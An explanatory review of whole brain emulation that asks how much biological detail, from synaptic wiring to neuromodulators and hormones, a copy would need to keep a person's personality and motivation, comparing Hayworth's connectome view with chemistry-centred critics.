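# How Much Biological Detail a Brain Emulation Needs to Preserve Personality and Motivation

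## What a brain emulation is and how its detail is graded

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of one particular brain, not only its outward behaviour. In most proposals, a machine slices a preserved brain and images it finely enough to show the connections between individual cells. Software then turns the images into an inventory of parts, and a computer uses the inventory to run a model, usually joined to a simulated body. The informal name for this is "uploading". A good enough copy would remember what the original person remembered and act roughly as that person would have.

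No one has emulated a human brain. According to the Allen Institute's May 2026 overview, *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, that goal is probably a few decades away, while full emulations of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish could come within three to eight years.

A brain has structure at every scale from whole regions down to single molecules, and no foreseeable computer could track all of it, so every emulation will leave something out. Experts disagree about how much it can leave out before the copy has a different character or wants different things. They also disagree about whether a slightly wrong copy would stay only slightly different from the original person or grow less like them over time. All the evidence about people is indirect.

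### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, and Sandberg and Bostrom gave it the meaning it now has for brains in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report widely known as the roadmap. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of description. A program that runs old console games on a laptop is an emulator because it reproduces what the console's processor and memory did, although it ignores the voltages in the circuits. That is usually enough, but Sandberg and Bostrom point out that reproducing an analogue video effect may take a detailed model of the electronics. Even for computers, the right level of detail depends on what one wants to keep.

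They also put the distinction in symbols. Let a system have a state x that changes step by step under a rule f, given inputs I, and let a second rule g turn the state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X and its own rules F and G *simulates* the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces nearly the same output. It *emulates* the system only if F is the same as the system's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. For a real brain, which is noisy and probably chaotic, the definition allows errors smaller than the brain's own noise. If F and f differ, the model and the system can agree on every output checked so far and still disagree on the next one.

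*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical review of the field, illustrates the difference with a diary. Suppose a large language model is trained on one person's diary until it reproduces the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, and many different brains could have written the same pages.

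The label "digital twin" can blur the distinction between simulation and emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The main scanning method, functional MRI, tracks blood oxygen, and as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, even the best machines average over hundreds to thousands of neurons at a time. A model trained on such data might predict brain activity very well, but it would be a simulation because it would not contain anyone's wiring.

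### The biological parts

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and, when the combined input is strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along its output fibre. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. How a neuron responds to input depends partly on its ion channels, which are proteins in its outer membrane that let charged particles through.

A *synapse* is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical called a neurotransmitter across a gap about 20 to 30 nanometres wide. A synapse's strength is the size of the effect that one signal has on the receiving cell. Strength differs between synapses and changes with experience. The *connectome* is the map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses.

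A *neuromodulator* is a signalling chemical, such as dopamine or serotonin, that changes how neurons respond, often across many cells at once. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators. Some spread well beyond the synapse that released them. In simulations they cite, a single release of dopamine was detectable up to 20 micrometres away, a range that includes many other synapses.

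*Hormones*, such as cortisol and testosterone, are chemicals that glands and other tissues release into the bloodstream. They mostly act over minutes to days. They reach the brain from the rest of the body, so a scan of the brain alone does not capture the organs that make them.

*Glia* are the brain cells that are not neurons. Some insulate nerve fibres, while others, called astrocytes, surround synapses and control the chemistry of the fluid there. Glia can also excite or inhibit nearby neurons, and waves of calcium spread through networks of glia, although biologists long thought these cells played only a supporting role.

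*Gene expression* is which genes a cell is using, and how strongly. Nearly every cell in a body carries the same genes, but their expression differs between cells. It determines the proteins a cell contains, including its ion channels and the receptors that detect neuromodulators.

### Personality, motivation and values

Personality means a person's stable tendencies of feeling and behaviour, such as how anxious, sociable or orderly they are. Psychologists measure it with trait questionnaires and ratings from people who know the person. Motivation is what moves a person to act at a given time and how strongly it does so. Values are what a person cares about and would endorse on reflection.

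Personality, motivation and values are usually aligned, but one can change without the others, and they can conflict. A warm, hard-working man with influenza may want only to sleep for a week, and nobody concludes that his character or principles have changed. A smoker who wishes she had never started has a strong motivation that conflicts with her values. Someone who loses a religious faith at forty may come to care about quite different things but remain as shy and punctual as before. A copied brain could therefore pass a test of one and fail a test of another. For example, it might give the same answers as the original person on a personality questionnaire and state the same convictions, but never act on them.

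### The eleven levels of emulation

The roadmap grades detail on a scale that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the 2007 workshop. Higher numbers mean finer detail, and from level 4 onwards each level includes everything in the previous one.

| Level | Name | What the model represents | What enters here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing, as in classic AI | |
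| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions, wired by a map common to the species | |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Groups of neurons and their connections, with activity averaged over time | |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing states of synapses | Synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the parts of each neuron, and "modulation states" | Neuromodulators, as effects on the cell |
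| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the products of metabolism | Neuromodulators, as chemicals |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression | Gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger units | |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit inside the cell | |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The positions of individual molecules | |
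| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | |

A level 1 model needs little computing power, but its builder would have to understand what each part of the mind does, which nobody does. Models further down the table require less of this understanding but more data and computing power. A level 10 model relies only on well-understood mechanics but needs an impossible amount of both. The roadmap's estimates of the computing power for a human brain range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, depending on the level.

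The scale grades how finely an emulation models the brain, not how much of the brain's biology it includes. Glia and hormones have no level of their own, so two teams could both build at level 5, one with astrocytes and a hormone system and the other with neurons alone. A level by itself also doesn't determine how the model learns. These gaps matter for personality and motivation because a builder could add or omit several of the disputed ingredients at almost any level.

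### What counts as success

Sandberg and Bostrom keep a separate scale for what an emulation achieves.

| Criterion | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all objects at a given size, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic brain-like activity, such as sleeping and waking states |
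| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a true continuation of the original person |

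Criteria 5 and 6a come closest to requiring that a personality survive. For an animal, meeting criterion 5 would mean that someone who knew the animal could recognise it in the copy. But the formal threshold is lenient, requiring only that the copy's activity be more similar to the original brain's than to any other brain's. People differ so much that a copy with noticeably weaker drive could still resemble its original more than it resembles anyone else.

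Criterion 6a has a weak and a strong form. The weak form requires only that the copy do the job, so it can miss a change of motive, because people do the same job well out of ambition, duty or fear. The strong form is a personalised Turing test, in which outsiders who know the person cannot tell whether an answer came from the person or the copy. This test would detect many changes of character, but its ability to detect a change of motive depends on how long the outsiders watch and what they ask the copy to do. A few hours of conversation seldom show whether someone will still be working on a dull project months later.

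None of the nine criteria mentions motivation or values. Criterion 6c might cover them by implication, but its test is the philosophical one of whether it would be rational for the person to care about the copy's future as their own. Sandberg and Bostrom set 6a to 6c aside as hard to define and concentrated on 1 to 5. They also wrote that it is not obvious how the criteria relate to one another. So the roadmap's estimates of the detail "needed" are usually for a working individual brain, and nobody had asked whether that brain would want what the original wanted.

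### What the workshop expected

The organisers informally polled participants on the resolution that whole brain emulation would need. The consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought an emulation might need elements of levels 8 and 9 at first, but that most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5 once researchers understood the basics. Sandberg and Bostrom don't say how many people made up the majority, and their acknowledgements list thirteen participants, so the poll is best treated as the informed guesses of a small group.

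Fiala thought that an emulation probably needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain. He thought it would probably need level 6 or finer to capture fully what ion channels, chemical signalling inside cells, adaptation of proteins and the randomness of synapses contribute to the brain's computing. Other participants put the minimum for individual properties at level 5. Much of the dispute about motivation concerns the difference between levels 4 and 6, because a level 4 model need not represent dopamine at all, while a level 6 model tracks how much of it there is and where.

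The roadmap also rates a list of complications by how likely an emulation is to need them. Four bear on personality and motivation.

- **Neuromodulators: very likely.** The rating covers only neurotransmitters and neuromodulators that science had not yet discovered. About the known ones the text is firmer still, calling a model of all their interactions "probably crucial" because they affect mood, consciousness, learning and perception.
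- **Body chemistry: somewhat likely.** The relevant compounds number perhaps 2,000 to 2,500, and most change no faster than from second to second. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the model would be involved but simple beside the brain itself.
- **New neurons and remodelling: somewhat likely.** Branches of neurons grow and retract over months, and some synapses change within hours or days. An emulation meant to run for only a few days could probably ignore the birth of new neurons. One meant to learn and adapt probably could not ignore the reshaping of branches and synapses.
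- **Glia: possible.** If glia process information in fine detail, storage needs would rise at least tenfold. Because their calcium signals take seconds or longer, computing needs would rise far less.

These estimates are informal, have no stated method, and are now eighteen years old. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the neuroscientist Randal Koene agreed with every rating in this group. Koene had attended the workshop but objected to relying on its report. He did not consider it a roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with scanning structure and did not explain how to work out what a component does from its inputs and outputs. He expected a successful emulation to work mostly at one level, with more detail where local dynamics required it, but he called this "strictly a hunch".

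### Scale separation

All of these estimates rest on the assumption that detail stops mattering below some level. This condition is called scale separation, and it means that one can predict a system's large-scale behaviour without tracking the smaller scale. It tends to hold when the two scales differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or time, so that they become uncoupled.

The roadmap uses a laser as its example. Vast numbers of atoms inside a laser interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, yet a physicist can simulate the laser accurately by following only the growth and decay of a few patterns of light. Turbulence in a fluid, by contrast, has no gap between scales at which a simulation can stop, so predicting the large-scale flow requires simulating the small scale as well.

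Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, write that the brain's processes range from molecular interactions to electric fields across the whole brain, and from events shorter than a millisecond to learning that takes years. An emulation could omit the finest of this detail if there is a level below which a simpler model is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where this cutoff might fall. One is the synapse, where a simple rule for the effect on signals and synaptic strengths might replace the detailed chemistry. Another lies between single molecules and their concentrations. They thought a cutoff at small columns of cortex, which would make it unnecessary to model individual neurons, was possible but less likely. They concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no cutoff exists.

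In an experiment by Houweling and Brecht, stimulating a single neuron could influence a sensory decision, so a tiny disturbance can change behaviour under the right conditions. This result counts against averaging neurons into groups, but it leaves open whether the model has to include anything smaller than a neuron.

Researchers can look for scale separation by emulating a small piece of nervous system at several resolutions and checking which ones reproduce its function. A positive result applies only to that piece and that function. Even if a coarse model of the retina were perfect, an equally coarse model of the circuits behind hunger or ambition might not be enough, since those circuits depend much more on slow chemistry.

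### The required detail, as of 2025

Seventeen years after the roadmap, the issue is no closer to being settled. Zanichelli and colleagues call it a "strictly empirical question" and one of three central challenges for the field. In their assessment, researchers do not know which data to collect first because they still poorly understand how much glia, neuromodulators, specific proteins and direct electrical junctions between neurons matter. Most existing models leave out neuromodulation, partly because validated sensors exist for only about 12 to 15 of the hundreds of neuromodulators and related signalling molecules.

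The review sets a minimum standard, which it calls a "minimal brain emulation". *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) restates it in plain language. The model needs a verified wiring diagram of all neurons, neurons divided into several compartments, and a variety of neural and non-neural cell types. It also needs full growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulator systems with feedback, a time resolution of a millisecond or better, and a virtual body. On the roadmap's scale, that is roughly level 5 with learning and chemistry added. The standard only defines what the review counts as an emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues stress that a model can meet it and still be inaccurate.

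Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements for brain emulation "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much detail is needed. They calculate that simulating a human brain with five compartments per neuron would take a computing cluster comparable to the largest that AI companies were building at the time. That model leaves out neuromodulators, glia, and the slow changes in synapses that store new memories.

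The review explicitly takes no position on personality, and its preface excludes the subject. It does summarise a dispute about the body's role. One side argues that hormones and other body chemistry constantly act on the brain, so capturing someone's baseline temperament and drives might require simulating that person's particular chemistry. The other side argues that the brain holds enduring traits and memories, that hormones mostly produce passing moods, and that people lose limbs and organs without becoming someone else. The second argument is stronger for identity and memory than for motivation, because a patient who loses a leg keeps roughly the same hormones, so the comparison does not test whether motivation would survive a change in body chemistry.

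Schons, who led the project, writes that it is "absolutely unclear" how accurate an emulation would need to be to preserve identity. He and his co-authors favour finding out in small animals first, by collecting every kind of data from the same individuals and seeing which kinds improve the model. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the project, puts the cost of one such effort in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and treats the answer as a precondition for scaling up to mammals.

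### Three questions about detail

People who argue over whether an emulation "needs" gene expression or glia are often answering different questions: which processes the computer must simulate as the emulation runs, which quantities someone must measure in the individual brain, and which quantities a builder can fill in from typical human data.

An emulation may need to simulate a feature of the brain without needing a record of its state in the original. Every emulation must simulate electrical activity, for example, but Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very unlikely that anyone needs to record that activity at the moment of scanning. People have remained themselves after comas, and after near-drowning in cold water temporarily stopped their brain activity. Losing the electrical state would probably cause amnesia for the time just before the scan.

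An emulation can use data on gene expression without simulating it. A level 5 model does not simulate genes, but the roadmap still lists the expression state of cells among the data a scan should collect, because it helps to show which ion channels and receptors a neuron has. A team could measure gene expression once and use it to set the properties of each cell. Whether those properties would stay accurate for years if gene expression is not simulated is a separate question.

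The spinal cord is one place where typical data might replace data from the individual. An emulation with a body probably needs a cord, but Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that a single generic one, scanned once, might work for everybody. The emulated brain would have to adapt to it, and the simulated body might be nearly paralysed for months of subjective time. They did not expect this to change the person, since people with spinal injuries remain who they were. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Koene made a similar distinction for proteins. He thought it fairly unlikely that anyone would have to map all the proteins in an entire brain, but very likely that researchers would study them thoroughly in representative samples to learn how to convert scan measurements into what a model needs.

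Sometimes one measurement can stand in for another. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Holler and colleagues showing that, in one area of mouse cortex, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. If that holds widely in humans, researchers could infer synaptic strengths from a structural scan without measuring them directly. Inferring function from structure in general remains unsolved.

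Filling in typical data is a particular risk for personality. It loses nothing where a value is the same in everyone, but where people differ, it makes the copy more like the average person. If part of what makes someone unusually driven or unusually calm lies in the number and placement of certain receptors, an emulation with standard receptors could simulate every relevant process correctly and still lose that trait. A claim that some level of detail is "enough" is therefore incomplete unless it also states which values came from the individual and which came from a reference brain.

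The distinction matters in practice to people who hope that emulations could help with the development of advanced AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines the hope that emulations could scale up trusted human thinking during a critical period. It also mentions a longer-term hope, that emulations could serve as a reference for what humans value. Both hopes depend on the copy's motives at least as much as on its intelligence. Its colleagues would have chosen the original person for good judgement and good intentions, and they would be wrong to extend the same trust automatically to an emulation that kept the person's memories and skills but wanted something slightly different.

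## The view that wiring and synapse strengths carry the person

On the most optimistic view, a connectome that includes the strength of each synapse contains almost everything that makes someone who they are. The main advocate of this view is Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who images brain tissue with electron microscopes and started a prize for preserving whole brains. He wants his own brain preserved, so he has a personal stake in being right.

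Hayworth argues that people differ from one another mostly because of what they have learned, and that brains store what they learn in which neurons connect and how strongly. Everything else, in his view, is machinery that all humans share, which scientists can work out once from other brains and reuse in every emulation. "There are no magic molecules in the brain that define us," he wrote in *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article* (2015), a reply to the worm neuroscientist Michael Hendricks.

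The emulation he has in mind falls between levels 4 and 5 of the roadmap. It divides each neuron into electrical compartments but replaces individual ion channels, receptors and gene activity with simplified equations.

### Temperament as a kind of memory

Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, separates a person's experience of the present moment from their store of memories. Memories here include skills, habitual reactions and learned ways of perceiving, as well as facts and events. He thinks only this store is unique to a person, and that momentary experience is much the same in everyone. For example, he writes that his own happiness is more like his friend John's happiness than like his own sadness.

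Hayworth explains temperament the same way. He may become furious when another driver cuts him off, while John shrugs. Both men are capable of fury, so Hayworth attributes the difference to learned perceptions and habits, which activate the "anger neurons" in one man but not the other. Someone who altered those memories could make a calm man violent, who would notice only the next time a driver provoked him.

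If this is right, copying a person's memories would copy their personality too. But Hayworth gives no evidence that temperament is learned, and twin studies find that genes account for a substantial part of personality differences between people. His view could still hold, because genes shape a brain's wiring as it grows, and a scan records wiring whatever its origin. However, genes also affect receptors and the enzymes that break down neuromodulators. The driving example assumes that both men's anger neurons are equally excitable. If John's are less excitable because of their chemistry, a copy of his wiring with standard neurons might get angry more easily than he does.

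### How brains keep what they learn

There is much more evidence that synapses store memories. *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* (Hayworth, 2018) covers four memory systems: the hippocampus records events, the striatum learns sequences of actions, the cortex gradually builds up general knowledge, and the amygdala attaches emotional significance to things. In the leading models of all four, learning strengthens or weakens the same class of synapse. These synapses use glutamate, the brain's main excitatory neurotransmitter, and sit on dendritic spines, tiny protrusions on a neuron's receiving branches.

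*An argument for the scientific and technical plausibility of mind uploading* (Hayworth, 2015) describes an experiment that tested the idea directly in mice. Researchers gave the mice a light-activated protein that appeared only in recently enlarged spines. A flash of light then shrank those spines, and the mice got worse at the task they had just learned, relative to a control task.

Most specialists accept that synapses matter for memory, but the evidence is incomplete. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) report in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence is still lacking. Hayworth quotes *What is memory?* (Poo, Pignatelli, Ryan and colleagues, 2016) as evidence of a "general consensus", but its abstract calls the mechanism of memory one of biology's great unsolved problems.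 Some researchers look for part of the memory record inside the cell, for example in RNA.

Even proof that synapses store everything a person has learned would tell us less about motivation than about memory. In Hayworth's own summary, the amygdala learns to associate what a person perceives with "more primary motivational inputs", and dopamine modulates learning in the striatum. Synapses could therefore record what someone has learned to want or fear, while the strength of the underlying drive depends on something else. A copy that preserved only the wiring and synapse strengths might still associate the smell of coffee with pleasure but want coffee less.

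### Shared machinery, and Koene's reservations

Hayworth would infer each neuron's remaining properties from its type. Experiments on other brains would establish the typical density of ion channels in each type of cell, and software would identify a cell's type from its shape in the scan. The main quantities left to measure in the individual would be synaptic strengths.

He expects the inevitable errors to do little harm. In many models of the cortex, networks settle into stable patterns of activity, and they still reach the right pattern when their input is incomplete or some neurons are damaged. Competition between neurons also tends to cancel out small differences among them. This is a good argument for errors that vary from one neuron to the next, but it doesn't cover an error shared by every cell of a given type.

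Randal Koene accepts much of this picture but wants more data. In his interview with Muehlhauser, he said that reproducing the timing and patterns of spikes may often be adequate. He pointed to Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus and to features that make the brain predictable, such as redundant groups of neurons. But his answer on scale separation was only "Yes-ish". He might add detail at the synapse to distinguish types of receptor, and he wanted extensive recordings of brain activity as well as a structural scan. Without such recordings, he said, reconstruction relies on libraries of correlations between structure and function.

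Koene's approach is to mark off a piece of brain, choose the signals that matter, and model how the piece turns inputs into outputs. An engineer studying a computer chip this way would track the ones and zeros and ignore the heat. People disagree about whether slow chemistry is one of the signals that matter for motivation or can be ignored. A model built only to reproduce spikes over a few seconds could miss a chemical signal that changes those spikes over an afternoon.

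### Brains that stop and restart

Surgeons can stop a person's brain activity and let it start again. To repair some aneurysms that are otherwise hard to reach, they cool the brain to about 10 °C, where neurons no longer communicate, and stop blood flow for up to an hour. Surgeons have used the technique on a limited scale since the late 1950s, and Hayworth cites hundreds of reports of patients who went on to lead high-functioning lives. Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar point about people who recovered after nearly drowning in cold water.

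Drug experiments also suggest that long-term memories have a stable physical basis. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) note in *What are memories made of?* that temporarily blocking protein production during training or shortly afterwards disrupts a new memory, but blocking it six or more days later has no effect on recall.

So a person can survive the loss of all ongoing electrical activity, which is important for emulation because a preserved brain has none. But these patients woke with the same receptors, ion channels and gene expression as before, and with the same glands supplying hormones. The surgery is a fair test of restarting an intact brain, but no patient has had a brain rebuilt from its wiring, which is a much harder task.

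Cold may temporarily remove some of the wiring. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite a study in which dendritic spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappeared in the cold and reappeared in the same places after rewarming. If the same happens in patients, something other than the spines must preserve information about where they belong.

The reports are also weak evidence about character, because a patient who came back slightly less ambitious could easily still be described as "high-functioning." Personality questionnaires given before and after, along with ratings from relatives, would be much more informative.

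### What neuroscientists believe about memory

Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory (a 12.1% response rate), and the other 279 had presented at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience (7.3%). About three-quarters of those who started the survey finished it.

| Question | Result |
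|---|---|
| Do long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could someone in principle read at least one specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its molecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| How likely is it that an ideally preserved brain retains enough information to decode some memories? | Median 41% |
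| How likely is it that an emulation could reproduce an animal's memory-based behaviour, given a structural map of its brain and recordings from other members of its species? | Median 40% |
| How likely is it if the recordings come from the same animal? | Median 62% |

The 70.5% figure favors Hayworth's view, but it overstates the agreement. Most respondents also thought that reading out a memory would at least sometimes require measuring the types and locations of individual molecules. Respondents were split on the preserved brain, with estimates clustering around roughly 10% and 75% and a median of 41%. The memory specialists' median was 30%, against 50% for the others, though the group was so small that this gap could be due to chance.

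The two questions about emulation are the most relevant to the idea of shared machinery. Replacing generic recordings with recordings from the same animal raised the median by 22 percentage points. Many respondents evidently doubted that a structural map and a library of typical cells would be enough, a view closer to Koene's than to Hayworth's.

The survey had no question about whether the emulation would have the same drives or temperament. It also didn't separate types of long-term memory, so it can't show whether respondents were more confident about remembered events than about the habits and emotional reactions that Hayworth's account of temperament depends on.

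### Reading a synapse's strength from its size

Hayworth's proposal needs a way to estimate synaptic strength from images of dead tissue. Holler, Köstinger, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, supplied the best evidence that this is possible. They recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then located the synapses between the same cells with an electron microscope. They found that a synapse's strength increased linearly with its size.

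Schuhknecht, one of the team, describes the method in his doctoral thesis. The experimenters triggered single spikes in one neuron and measured the response in the other, keeping only recordings that stayed stable for at least 100 consecutive trials. They used a dye to trace both cells and check every point where the two might touch. Two experts then independently measured each synapse without knowing how strong the connection was.

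The finding fits with other work on glutamate synapses, whose strength can be read reliably from their shape, according to *Mitochondrial Ultrastructure Is Coupled to Synaptic Performance at Axonal Release Sites*. The probability that a synapse releases its transmitter also increases with the size of the area that releases it. This matters because earlier recordings from rats made release probability seem a serious obstacle to inferring strength from structure. In those recordings, described in *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers*, connection strength varied 20-fold and depended only weakly on the number of synapses. In simulations, release probability accounted for most of the variation.

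Measuring synapse size still leaves some things out. Holler and colleagues found that a synapse has at least 2.7 release sites on average. According to the University of Zurich, this lets it regulate its strength more dynamically than researchers had thought. Synapse sizes also change spontaneously, as *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* points out, so a scan captures only their sizes on the day it is taken.

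The bigger limitation for motivation is that the mouse experiment tested only glutamate synapses between one kind of neuron in one region. It doesn't show how to convert synapse size to strength for cells that release dopamine or serotonin, which can act well beyond the synapse.

### What preserved tissue reveals

Hayworth favours aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which starts by pumping the fixative glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels. The fixative kills the patient almost instantly and binds proteins into a mesh. Antifreeze then allows cooling to about −130 °C without ice. Researchers have preserved whole rabbit and pig brains this way, and Hayworth's own images of samples showed crisp synaptic detail and connections he could trace.

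Electron microscopy can reveal the shape of each neuron, its connections, the size of its synapses and the packets of transmitter inside them. Hayworth considers the tracing of neurons unambiguous at a resolution of 10 nanometres. But different receptor proteins look alike in these images. Labels can identify particular proteins, but usually only one or two per slice. Hayworth's plan to stain several ion channels throughout a brain relies on labels that do not yet exist, and in 2018 he called it the most speculative part of his proposal up to that point.

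Expansion microscopy is better at identifying molecules. Researchers embed tissue in a gel that swells to 16 to 24 times its original width, which makes synapses large enough to see with ordinary light microscopes. Current versions resolve details of about 20 nanometres in the plane of the image and 50 nanometres in depth. Fluorescent antibodies can mark four to six kinds of protein at once and up to about 20 over repeated rounds. That would cover a useful selection of receptors, but only a fraction of the brain's signalling molecules.

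Researchers can't use either technique to observe a preserved neuron responding, because fixation destroys the differences in electrical charge and chemical concentration that living cells maintain. Fixation preserves a molecule's location, but researchers have to work out what the molecule does from experiments on living tissue.

### Inferring the missing molecules

Hayworth's supporters reply that much of the detail that is invisible under a microscope can be predicted from what is visible. Robert McIntyre, who helped develop the preservation method, made this case in a comment on Hayworth's response to Hendricks. He thought Hendricks used "connectome" to mean a diagram of which cells connect, while Hayworth used it to mean everything an expert could infer from detailed images. If a neuron's shape identifies its type, and other experiments have shown which molecules that type contains,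 an expert can infer the molecules from the images.

This is a strong reply to the charge that a wiring diagram contains no chemistry, but it works less well for differences within a type. Hendricks gave the example of a worm that learns to avoid a taste when one form of insulin receptor moves to certain synapses. He knew of no evidence that the synapses changed shape, though as far as he knew nobody had checked with an electron microscope. McIntyre thought it unlikely that learning would leave no visible trace. Hayworth himself concedes a possible exception in mammals, the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, which may store some learned timing inside the cell. If such exceptions matter, he would measure a few key ion channels directly, and he points out that the preservation method keeps them in place.

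Differences between people are harder to capture, because using typical values for each cell type makes the copy more like the average person. Preservation should keep DNA intact, so a team could read the person's genome and correct for some inherited differences. The team would still have to measure any changes in gene expression caused by years of stress, illness or medication.

Hayworth's last safeguard is to adjust the emulation after it starts. In a fictional account of a revival in 2098, specialists notice that activity in the striatum is 20% lower than expected and adjust the dopamine circuits. Over the following weeks they test fear, love, boredom and sexual attraction, and check each response against the person's memories of similar experiences. This could work well for the taste of vanilla ice cream, since the person can say that it seems too sour. It is less dependable for motivation,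 because a copy with too little drive might remember working every weekend and see no reason to want to be like that again.

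## The view that brain chemistry sets what a person wants

Critics of the wiring view expect a copy that preserves only the wiring to remember everything but want less, or want something else. They can accept that synapses store most of what a person has learned, but they claim that separate groups of cells deep in the brain, working largely through chemistry, determine how much any of it matters to the person.

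An emulation of a doctor who volunteers at a night clinic could remember every shift, treat patients as well as she does and explain why the work is worth doing. But whether the doctor goes in on a given night also depends on how tired she feels, how strongly a stranger's distress moves her and how satisfying the last shift was. Those things depend partly on how much of certain chemicals her cells release and which receptors other cells carry, and a map of connections and synapse sizes contains neither. If the builders filled in the wrong values, the emulation could choose not to go in, even if it passed every test of memory and skill.

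### Small groups of cells with a wide reach

Most of the brain's dopamine comes from neurons in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem. Noradrenaline comes mainly from a small cluster called the locus coeruleus, and serotonin from the raphe nuclei along the brainstem's midline. Just above the brainstem, the hypothalamus makes oxytocin and many other peptides, which are short chains of amino acids that can act as signals. The fibres of these cells branch so widely that a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons can influence much of the rest.

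Some dopamine neurons fire more when things turn out better than expected and less when they turn out worse, and the rest of the brain uses this signal to learn what is worth repeating. Noradrenaline raises alertness, serotonin affects mood, and the hypothalamus regulates hunger, thirst, sleep and some social behaviour. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) cites experiments linking particular groups of cells in these regions to wants and aversions as specific as thirst, itch and the distress of being alone.

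### The learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has used these facts to build a theory of the whole brain, which the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explained for general readers in the magazine Asterisk. Byrnes divides the brain into a *learning subsystem*, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and a *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem produces little of use at birth and gradually builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired. It runs innate reflexes and sends the signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns to pursue or avoid.

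Humans and squirrels have similar learning machinery, but humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts. In Byrnes's theory, they learn different things because their steering subsystems reward different things. These subsystems reward play, exploration and the company of others, as well as food and warmth.

The theory has to explain how hardwired circuits can respond to ideas that didn't exist when those circuits evolved. Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He feels shame, even though his brainstem has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains circuits called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one particular steering signal. An assessor starts with inputs from many neurons, keeps those that help it predict the signal and weakens the rest. After enough experience, the thought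 "she saw me get that wrong" activates the assessor for shame. The steering subsystem responds to the assessor, so it doesn't need a concept of a scientist.

If Byrnes is right, a good scan should preserve which people, places and ideas someone associates with shame or pride. Those associations are stored in the assessors' learned connections, but how much shame hurts depends on the steering subsystem.

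Marblestone says the theory's details are far from validated, but some animal evidence fits it. When a young songbird practises, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches a remembered song. When it sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. So the reward depends on both a comparison inside the brain and the social setting. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of their main learning centre. This roughly fits the idea that brains use many separate training signals.

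The cell types of the mouse brain also support this view. Recent atlases identify thousands of types of neuron, and Chen and Macosko report that the greatest diversity is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex and other learning regions mostly repeat the same types. Chen and Macosko argue that this is because a learning system can grow by adding copies of the same unit, while each innate drive or reflex needs its own circuitry.

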